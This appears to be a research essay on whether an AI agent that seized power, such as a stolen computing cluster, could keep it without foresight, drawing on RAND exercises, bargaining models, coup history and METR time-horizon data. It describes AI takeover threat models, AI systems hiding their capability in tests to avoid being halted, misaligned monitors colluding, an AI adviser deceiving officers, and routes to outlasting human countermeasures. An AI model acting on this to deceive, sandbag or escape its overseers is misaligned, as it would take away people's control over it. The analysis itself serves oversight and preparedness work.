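How much foresight a holder needs depends on how good its opponents are. In the two-site game, the rule "rebuild what is down" was enough against owners who could strike only one site at a time, but not against those who could secretly prepare to strike both. Humans trying to recover power from an AI have to notice that something is wrong, work out that an AI did it, agree on a response and carry it out. If they are bad at any one of these steps, even an AI that never looks ahead may keep power.

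Suppose that each month the cluster's owners have a 95% chance of noticing what the agent is doing, then an 80% chance of attributing it correctly, a 50% chance of getting the bank and the power company to agree on a response, and a 50% chance that the response works. They then recover the cluster in 19% of months, and the agent has an 8% chance of lasting a year. If the chance of agreement falls to 5%, the agent's chance rises to 79%, although its own abilities haven't changed. (This is a little generous to the agent, since owners who noticed the theft in January don't have to notice it again in February.)

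### Noticing

The cluster's administrators notice within hours because they can't log in. A seizure spread across many companies' computers could be harder to spot. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing such events and didn't agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Detection relied on tests before release and the developer's own monitoring afterwards, with little outside checking. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and anyone can modify an open model without oversight.

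Even if someone notices, an emergency response may not follow. Developers' safety frameworks differed on escalation, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend shared detection criteria, tracking of computing resources, whistleblower protection and regular drills. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

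An AI that seized power opportunistically might be easier to notice than one that had planned to. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a case in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If a highly capable AI would lose little by hiding its ability and values continuing to run, it has a reason to look weaker in tests, whether or not it is aligned with humans. But it has this reason only if it foresees that humans would halt it.

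Relying on AI systems to monitor one another adds another weakness. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 20% of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 80% of their resources, the expected loss from misalignment is 40%, which exceeds the 20% gained by leaving humans nothing. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer misaligned systems as misalignment spreads among them. Once half the population is misaligned, the expected loss falls to 20%, and in Mohseni's model the misaligned systems take over from there. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

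### Working out who did it

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the fifty players, seven were current or former top officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Experience varied a lot between groups. Nine of the twelve players in the third group were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had government experience.

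Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, players learned that a massive cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

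In the first turn, the players' choices depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

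A wrong guess could therefore help an AI more than a delay would. If the United States had mobilised against China in the first week, it would have struggled to get Chinese help in the second. The AI's opponents would have been divided without the AI predicting or arranging anything.

The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Similarly, the cluster's owners could stop the agent by cutting the power, even if they wrongly blamed a dismissed employee.

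In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know which systems were most at risk, or how to shut down the dangerous ones without shutting down everything. They wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and a response plan written before the crisis. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible.

That pessimism comes partly from the scenario, in which the AI had already spread around the world before the players knew it existed. RAND's designers also chose the one-week delay, and no player acted as the AI, so the exercise can't show how long attribution would take or whether a response would work. The exercise is better evidence that experienced officials would enter such a crisis without a plan.

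### Agreeing on a response

Most of the players' plans required other people's help. Private companies run the networks and robots, and foreign companies may have built many of the machines. All four groups thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and wanted a channel to Beijing in place beforehand. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

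The critics expect people who have lost power to find allies. Balance-of-power theory, from international relations, similarly predicts that when one state threatens to become a hegemon and dominate the others, they will arm themselves and ally to stop it. The theory rests mainly on the history of modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) compares it with a much longer record. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), presents eight case studies, including the Middle East in the time of Assyria, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Across this longer record, a single power repeatedly came to dominate the others.

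Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why states might fail to unite against a rising power. Stopping it benefits every state it threatens, including those that do nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A neighbouring state may accept mild terms to avoid destruction, and a distant one may join the stronger side for a share of the gains. States may also be unsure which of several ambitious powers is the real danger. These problems can arise without any skill on the rising power's part, but a skilful power can make them worse by buying off some opponents and setting factions against each other.

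Europe has a better record of resistance, at least on land. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries European states often allied against a potential hegemon on the continent. Alliances against the leading sea power were much less frequent. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and alliances with it became more common. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about market access than about taking territory from other great powers.

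Members of a coalition against an AI would also be tempted to let others do the work, and would also be unsure where the danger lay. They might make separate deals with the AI. The power company, for example, might make one if the agent on the cluster offered to pay double. Levy and Thompson's results suggest that an AI that took computing power but left governments their territory might meet less resistance than one that took over a country.

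Assyria and Rome had their own farmers and soldiers, whereas an AI may depend on its opponents for electricity and chips, so those opponents could hurt it just by refusing to trade. But the AI could also be running inside their networks, as in RAND's second turn, which would make it hard for them to plan together. States that submitted to a hegemon could also look at how it had treated others, while nobody has seen what terms an AI would offer or whether it would keep them.

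The historical hegemons had rulers who could plan bribes and alliances in advance, so their success is weaker evidence about a power holder that lacks foresight. Such a holder would still benefit when its opponents failed to cooperate, but it wouldn't see in time which of them it needed to buy off.

### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three measures with global effects that the United States might take quickly and alone. He considers only an AI that has spread globally, or is likely to, and that poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

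The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses to damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 explosions would cover the mainland United States with strong pulses, and that about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody could know how badly the pulses would damage computers without trying it. The pulses could also destroy the electricity and communications that humans would need to keep fighting, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that something like a power cut would probably be better where responders can identify specific targets.

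A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The largest network companies could stop routing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. Vermeer thinks it would be more feasible to shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them have headquarters in the United States and the other three are in friendly countries. Physically disconnecting everything would take too long, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. But disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

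None of these methods would remove the AI. Responders would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate their work. A shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial control systems, and would cause massive economic harm if nobody had prepared for it.

Vermeer's third option is specialised "tool AI", of which he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage to human infrastructure, but they remain highly speculative. A hunter might need so much independence to win that humans could lose control of it too. Its major advantage would be that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI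 might have to gather computing power from many scattered machines.

Vermeer judges that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together beforehand and focus on prevention. He is considering the hardest case, an AI that might be able to survive without human maintainers, which an agent in a single building clearly couldn't do.

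Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, are more hopeful about protecting important systems in advance. They note that even an AI far more intelligent than any human would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their RAND report, welcomes the aim but doubts many of the safeguards. It is more positive about requiring several people to act together to bypass a control. An AI with a 30% chance of persuading each of five guards would have about a 0.24% chance of persuading all five, if they decided independently. But the commentary warns that the necessary security reviews could take years, that an enormous amount of equipment would need protection, and that many decision-makers don't yet believe in the danger.

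### Cutting off supplies

Humans may be able to stop the AI without attacking it. If it relies on people to generate its electricity, make its chips and replace broken parts, it will fail when they stop. The agent on the cluster loses 100 of its 10,000 chips each month and needs 8,000, so a complete boycott by chip sellers would leave it short after 20 months. A power company could stop it in a day by cutting off its electricity. Foreseeing a shortage helps the agent only if it stocks up or finds a way to make its own supplies before the boycott begins.

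Mohseni's model shows when this dependence gives humans enough leverage to do well when dealing with an AI that doesn't care about them. Humans and a single AI divide one unit of resources. The AI wants only its own output, which is proportional to the share it keeps. It is fully productive only if humans get at least a share $\bar{x}$, enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction $\theta$ of that level. If $\theta$ is 0, the AI can produce nothing without humans, and if it is 1, the AI doesn't need them. Humans need a share $x_h$ to be as well off as they were before AI.

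Mohseni's first theorem is that some division of the resources leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if, and only if,

$$\theta < 1-\max(\bar{x},x_h)$$

If the AI kept all the resources and did without humans, it would produce $\theta$ of its maximum output. If it gave humans a large enough share $x$, it would produce $1-x$ of that maximum, so it gains from sharing only if $x$ is less than $1-\theta$. If humans need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, and a tenth to keep working, a deal can benefit both sides until the AI is 80% independent ($\theta = 0.8$). The AI's capability doesn't change this threshold, because greater capability increases its output with and without humans in the same proportion.

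The theorem also covers the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, expressed as a fraction $\gamma$ of the AI's maximum output. The AI may be willing to leave humans a share of up to $1-\theta+\gamma$. Once it is fully independent ($\theta = 1$), this limit falls to $\gamma$, which could shrink as the AI grows. Destroying $3 million of output a year would be a 10% loss for an AI that produced $30 million, but a 0.1% loss for one that produced $3 billion.

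Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that the damage humans can do doesn't grow as fast. The model is about how well humans would do in a bargain rather than whether they could take back what an AI had seized, though both depend on what humans can withhold or destroy.

The AI in the model knows what it would get with and without human help, but a short-sighted agent might not. For example, an agent that had a year's supply of spare parts but could plan only three months ahead might conclude that it didn't need its suppliers and offer them nothing. By the time it could foresee the shortage, the suppliers might all have joined the owners.

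Even an AI that depends heavily on humans may be able to play its suppliers off against one another. Mohseni shows that if it can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group no better off than if it had refused to sell. A boycott by one power company achieves little if another will supply the AI. Cutting off the AI's supplies therefore usually takes the same kind of agreement as attacking it. The exception is when one group controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as its chips. That group alone then has leverage, and may use it for its own benefit.

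Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on humans, but gives no date for either. One is AI that can do all the work humans do, and the other is robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. New tasks for humans might also keep appearing, so the dependence might never end. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI spends about two years building up factories and robots before it turns on humanity in mid-2030, but a single scenario is weak evidence of how long the dependence would last. An AI that seized power before either development would still need people to keep its machines running.

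Humans who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. In another part of Mohseni's model, humans halt the development of a more independent AI if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. An AI that had just seized power might therefore face the most pressure in its first months, when it would also need human help most.

### What a reactive holder could survive

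A reactive holder does best against countermeasures that arrive one at a time and leave it something to respond with.

| Countermeasure | Could a reactive holder survive it? |
|---|---|
| Owners cut the power at one site | Yes, if it is already running at another |
| One supplier stops selling | Yes, if another can deliver before stocks run out |
| Global internet shutdown | Probably at first, but its copies would struggle to coordinate while responders removed them |
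| AI built to hunt it down | Uncertain, and harder if responders keep improving the hunter |
| Electromagnetic pulses | Uncertain, and humans might suffer more than the AI |
| Every supplier refuses something it can't make | No, once its stocks run out |
| All its sites lose power at once, without warning | No |

Standing routines would improve the holder's chances against the first two, because they would already have provided a second site and sensible stocks. Routines wouldn't be enough against a complete boycott, which could defeat even a far-sighted holder that had no other source of supplies. Foresight would help most against the simultaneous power cut, since the holder would have to act while its opponents were still preparing.

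The two countermeasures that a reactive holder could not survive, a complete boycott and a simultaneous power cut, are also among the hardest for humans to organise. The boycott needs every important supplier to refuse a paying customer, perhaps for many months. The power cut needs responders to find every site and keep their plans secret. If the AI is in a few known data centres, one government and a handful of companies might manage either. If it has spread through networks worldwide, as in RAND's exercise, rival states would have to cooperate, and a holder with very little foresight could last for as long as they failed to agree.

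## What coups, conquests and occupations show about foresight

If the critics are right, those who keep seized power should be the ones who plan ahead. People have seized power from one another often enough to test this, but only indirectly, because nobody has measured how far ahead hundreds of rulers planned. But political scientists have recorded how long rulers lasted and who removed them, which gives some idea of whether planning, resources, disorganised opponents or luck made the difference.

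### Rulers who took office by force

*Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) presents a dataset of 3,025 spells in power in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. It classes 549 of the leaders' entries (18%) as irregular, meaning that they broke the country's rules and conventions, as a coup does. Leaders who entered irregularly were more than three times as likely as others to lose power irregularly. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024) uses the same source for 1945 to 2015 and reports that 158 of 308 irregular entrants (51%) lost power irregularly, compared with 213 of 1,472 regular entrants (14%).

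So the critics are right that seized power is unusually easy to lose, though some of the gap probably comes from the countries where coups happen. Between December 1908 and July 1915, eight Haitian presidents in a row lost power: four went into exile, one went to prison and three died violently. It is unlikely that all eight were short-sighted. Rulers in their position had strong reason to think ahead, since only 19% of the 567 leaders in the dataset who lost office irregularly and whose fate is known escaped exile, prison and death in the following year.

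Goemans and colleagues also report that, in preliminary analyses, the effect of an irregular entry was strong at first and faded with time. Rulers who survive the first years may build better defences, but the loss rate would fall even if nobody learned anything, because the weakest rulers tend to fall first. Suppose half of all coup leaders have a 40% chance of falling each year, the other half have a 5% chance, and neither half ever improves. The average loss rate is 22.5% in the first year and only about 8% in the sixth. By then most of the remaining rulers are those who faced the lower risk from the start, though a biographer might credit their survival to foresight.

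How long rulers keep power seems to depend a good deal on what they already control when they seize it. Zhu finds that leaders who entered by coup lasted about 5.4 years on average, while incumbents who illegally extended their own time in office, which Zhu calls an autocoup, lasted about 10.8 years afterward. If loss rates were constant, roughly 19% and 9% would leave office each year, counting every kind of exit. (Zhu counts an autocoup as successful only if the extension lasts at least six months, which raises the second average a little.) Zhu's explanation is that incumbents don't have to dismantle a government and build a new one, so they make fewer enemies and can make changes gradually. Sudduth's *The Rise Predicts the Fall* similarly argues that a leader who uses a large, loyal coalition to overthrow a whole regime may be safer for having done so, because potential rivals have seen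 what the coalition can do. The agent on the cluster would have neither an incumbent's existing control nor such a coalition.

### Allies who could remove a ruler

Goemans and colleagues classify 501 irregular removals by who carried them out. Insiders (the leader's own soldiers, officials or fellow junta officers) account for 334, or two thirds. Rebels account for 54, foreign force for 45 and popular protest for 31. Insiders are therefore the greatest threat to a ruler who has seized power, even though he needs their help to keep it.

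People who want to overthrow a ruler have to act together, which is difficult. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination game. Most officers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid a war within the army, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce that they have won can succeed if enough officers believe them. The same logic protects a sitting ruler as long as every potential plotter expects the rest to stay loyal. He doesn't need to predict anything to benefit from this, but the officers' expectations can change within an hour, which leaves him little time to react.

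Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models how a ruler might escape this danger. A dictator shares power with allies and can take more of it at their expense. They can try to deter him by threatening a coup. While that threat is credible, the dictatorship is "contested". If he gains so much power that the threat is no longer credible, the dictatorship becomes "established".

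A simplified example shows why small steps can work. Suppose a ruler's allies control ten ministries and a coup would succeed 80% of the time. Each ministry the ruler takes lowers that chance by eight percentage points. The allies expect to die if a coup fails, which they consider as bad as losing twenty ministries. When the ruler takes the first ministry, a coup to get it back would have an expected gain of 0.8 ministries and an expected loss of 4, so they let it go. If they realised that he would eventually take all ten, the expected gain would be 8 and they would fight. But after he has taken two, the chance of success is 64%. The expected gain from saving all ten is then only 6.4 and the expected loss is 7.2, so a coup is no longer worthwhile.

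The ruler in this example can follow the rule "take another ministry whenever nobody will fight for it". His allies are the ones who need foresight, and they need it before he takes the second ministry. The allies in Svolik's model, by contrast, understand where the ruler's grabs lead, but they can't see clearly whether he is making one, and a mistaken coup could kill them. The model shows how a holder's loss rate could fall without a master plan, which is what defenders of the idea of opportunistic takeover need. It doesn't prove that a short-sighted ruler would succeed, because Svolik's ruler is a strategist too.

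Few dictators get that far. Roughly two thirds of those who ruled between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders removed more than two thirds of that group. The median dictator in this period ruled for about three and a half years.

Some rulers speed the process up by purging their rivals. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that they do this when rivals are temporarily too weak to stage a coup, notably just after a coup has brought the ruler to power. This involves more than opportunism because, as Koga (2013) points out in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, a purge may provoke the rivals to strike at once and benefits the ruler only in the long term. Zhu mentions two that went wrong. President Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him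 in 1971. Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister of Pakistan, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf in 1999 and lost power to him shortly afterwards.

A ruler may need to look several months ahead to see that a purge is worthwhile. Suppose the purge carries a 10% risk of immediate overthrow but cuts his monthly risk of losing power from 3% to 1%. His chance of surviving three months is 87% with the purge and 91% without it. Over a year, the figures are 80% and 69%. The purge improves his overall chance of survival only from the sixth month, so a ruler with a three-month planning horizon would leave his rivals alone and let them recover. This fits the narrower version of the critics' argument, that a ruler needs to see months ahead, not decades.

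Rulers have also turned much of their defence into routines, which political scientists call coup-proofing. They set up a presidential guard outside the army's command, move officers around before any of them can build a following, give the most sensitive posts to relatives and have several intelligence services watch one another. A new ruler can copy these routines from a neighbouring dictator without foreseeing which general will plot against him. But making it harder for officers to coordinate a coup may also make the army less effective in battle, and Zhu notes that leaders who reduce the risk of a coup may increase the risk of rebellion and civil war.

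### A seizure kept: Chile, 1973

On 11 September 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The dictatorship that followed lasted nearly 17 years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover because it was difficult to prevent and reverse.

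General Augusto Pinochet led Chile's 1973 coup but had not planned to. Naval and air force officers did much of the plotting, and he committed himself only about two days beforehand. Zhu recounts that the military leaders at first intended to take turns as president, but abandoned the idea as Pinochet consolidated his control. He later claimed in a memoir that he had been preparing the coup since 1972. Fellow plotters contradicted him, and historians have generally not believed him. If the other plotters had not spoken, he would now seem to have been very far-sighted.

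Pinochet was more deliberate once in power. Within about fifteen months he had the title of president and a secret police force that answered to him. In 1978 he forced out the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, his main rival in the junta. This looks like Svolik's process, with each step making the next one safer. He also had advantages that few people who seize power have. The armed forces stayed united, and Allende's supporters had few weapons.

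Robert Barros found in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that the members of Chile's junta took power without having settled how they would rule, and that the rules they later adopted to protect the separate services from one another also constrained Pinochet. Their 1980 constitution scheduled a vote in 1988 on whether he should continue. He lost, the rest of the junta would not help him overturn the result, and he left the presidency in March 1990.

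Chile is a good counterexample to the idea that a lasting seizure of power has to begin as part of a long-range plan. It is much weaker evidence that a ruler can then keep power without foresight, because Pinochet's secret police existed to find opponents before they could act, and he removed Leigh while he still had the support to do it.

### Small land grabs, and one that failed

A state's seizure of a small piece of territory may be the closest human equivalent of an opportunistic takeover. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land explains few of the attempts since 1945. They think the people responsible more often want to be seen seizing it, and they trace many attempts to officers' hopes of promotion. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* finds that turbulence at home makes land grabs more likely. Seizing land for these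 reasons doesn't require much thought about who will hold it in twenty years.

Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small region first and tried to avoid a war afterwards. In this strategy, called a *fait accompli*, the attacker hopes to take so little that the owner would rather lose it than fight.

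In roughly a third of land grabs, the state that lost the land makes no immediate attempt to recover it. Most of the attempts that states do make succeed, so seizers keep the land in somewhere between one third and two thirds of cases, leaving aside later attempts to recover it. When they do keep it, the owner's reluctance to fight explains more than any continuing skill on the seizer's part. The seizer has to predict only how the owner will respond, but Altman finds that miscalculated land grabs have started many of the wars since 1945.

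Argentina made this mistake in the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in 1982. Lawrence Freedman and Virginia Gamba-Stonehouse reconstruct the decision in *Signals of War* (1990). Argentina's ruling junta had been planning an invasion for later in the year. By then the southern winter would have made a British response harder, and Britain, which was cutting its navy, might have had fewer ships to send. In March, a dispute over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the island of South Georgia led the junta to bring the invasion forward. Argentine troops landed on 2 April. The junta expected Britain to protest and negotiate, and had meant to leave only a small garrison.

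The first ships of a British task force sailed three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Argentina had to improvise a defence. It sent thousands more soldiers, many of them barely trained conscripts. But it didn't extend the islands' main runway for its fast jets, so they had to fly from the mainland at the edge of their range. The garrison surrendered on 14 June, 73 days after the invasion, and General Leopoldo Galtieri, the junta's leader, lost power within days.

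Poor foresight clearly hurt Argentina. It invaded the Falklands earlier than it had planned and didn't prepare for Britain's response. Britain hadn't looked far ahead either. It had no detailed plan for retaking the islands and put its task force together in days. It won with better-trained troops, a stronger navy and American help. It was also lucky, since about a dozen bombs hit its ships without exploding. This case offers the critics some comfort because it suggests that people who have lost something can recover it by reacting quickly, if they have the means and the will to fight.

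### Why most occupations fail

In February 2003, the US army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, replied that it made no sense for the occupation to need as many soldiers as the war. Edelstein (2004) opens *Occupational Hazards* with this disagreement over whether holding a country is harder than seizing it, and looks for an answer in 24 completed military occupations since 1815.

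Edelstein counts an occupation as a success if it secured the occupier's interests well enough to justify the cost, and those interests stayed secure long after the troops had left. By this standard seven succeeded (29%), four had mixed results and thirteen failed (54%). These figures don't show how often occupiers lost control, because Edelstein includes only those who meant to leave from the beginning, and some kept control for a long time and still failed. The United States, for example, occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934, left when no foreign threat seemed to justify staying, and gained little from the occupation.

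Edelstein argues that occupations usually take years to succeed, but that a long occupation provokes nationalist resistance and tires the occupier. The occupier can have more time if the population needs help to rebuild, shares an enemy with the occupier, or believes the occupier's promise to leave. Five of the seven occupations where people wanted help succeeded, and eleven of the thirteen where they did not need it failed.

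Planning explains little of this record. Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, when Germans and Japanese put up with American troops because they feared the Soviet Union. American officials had not arranged this. At first they leaned towards limiting German and Japanese industry, and they reversed the policy once the Cold War began. They also had enormous resources, including an initial force of 450,000 in Japan, and Japan paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid. Nine of the seventeen occupations that tried to remake a country's politics and economy had full or mixed success, compared with two of the seven that sought only security. The difference might reflect better planning, or occupiers may have invested more in countries they cared about.

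Occupiers did best where the people they ruled had their own reasons not to resist. Any holder of seized power could benefit from such reasons without foreseeing them, but would lose the benefit when they went away.

### When the supporters are machines

The human record has no example of a ruler who completely lacked foresight. Even Galtieri, who badly misjudged Britain, could think about the coming winter and the retirement of British ships. The studies can suggest whether unusually good planning helps a ruler, but they can't show how long someone who couldn't plan past next week would last. Human rulers also grow old, need successors and depend on armed supporters, and an AI might have none of these problems.

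Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, examines what would happen if the armed supporters were machines. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions. But even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers who will obey him. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all these jobs, strikes would lose much of their force and soldiers could no longer protect anyone by refusing to obey. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him take over. In Svolik's terms, his dictatorship might be established almost from the first day.

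The Archigos figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a ruler has a 15% chance each year of losing power irregularly, and two thirds of that risk comes from insiders. His chance of lasting ten years is about 20%. If loyal machines removed the threat from insiders and nothing else changed, his annual risk would fall to 5% and his chance of lasting ten years would rise to about 60%, with no improvement in his foresight. The real effect could be smaller, because opponents who could no longer organise a coup might rebel or seek help from abroad.

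Machines would also bring new dangers for the ruler. Forethought warns that many military systems could share the same software flaws, so hackers might capture or disable most of an army at once. A developer might have made the systems secretly loyal to somebody else. If the systems had hidden goals of their own, a human might hold power after a coup only until the systems took it for themselves. Copies of one system could all change sides together, without the uncertainty about what others will do that a human general faces. The ruler therefore could not wait for the first sign of disloyalty before acting, because by then he might have no army left.

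AI could also make Singh's coordination problem much easier to solve. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An AI adviser seeking power for itself could send the same message, and would only need to recognize that the officers relied on it.

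An AI in charge of such an army would have no generals to purge. The agent on the cluster is much worse off, since it has no soldiers and never had the support of the bank or the power company. An AI would get the benefits that Forethought describes only if people had already put machines in the important jobs. Forethought expects that many humans who might seize power would also be opportunists, acting only if they had an easy chance. It therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. An opportunist, human or machine, would then still need allies, who could defect.

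## Whether an AI able to seize power would lack foresight

The critics' argument depends on an AI that is strong enough to seize power but too short-sighted to keep it. If the abilities that let an agent break into a computing cluster also let it anticipate what the owners will do months later, such an AI will hardly ever exist, and it won't matter much whether it could hold power. If hacking ability and foresight develop separately, such AIs could exist for years.

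### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time $t$. The curve has roughly the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

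where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls $h$ the 50% time horizon.

In March 2025 the longest such horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

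The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time don't mean equal gains in ability. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

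Forecasters have also struggled to predict time horizons. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure was close to her January guess, though it was measured on a harder set of tasks.

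None of these figures measures how far ahead an AI can plan. METR says that its measure isn't how long an AI can act on its own, and that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An agent could do this for a week by reacting to each bug and remembering what it had tried. But the cluster's owners, unlike a bug, might wait three months and then attack at night. METR has not tested agents in months of conflict with an opponent who adapts.

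An agent that succeeds half the time overall may still fail some tasks every time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An opponent who discovered which problems the agent always failed could keep creating them.

### Judgment and messier work

AI does worse when success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Designing a good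 test partly means anticipating how a clever model might get around it, so it is closer than debugging to the kind of problem the owners face.

OpenAI measured its agents on work that its own researchers gave them, in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimated how often agents finished without human help, grouping tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

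| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If these agents succeed half the time on tasks that take about two to four hours, their horizon on real work is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. They also succeeded more often at some kinds of work than others, with 79% success at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Many copies of the agent on the cluster would be doing monitoring, so the higher figure favours the defenders.

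In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, they predict time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and keeping a stolen cluster would be messier still.

An earlier OpenAI report covered the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says high-level planning remained rare in the agents' work, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This could mean the agents plan badly, or that researchers prefer to plan the work themselves.

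### Simulated businesses and games

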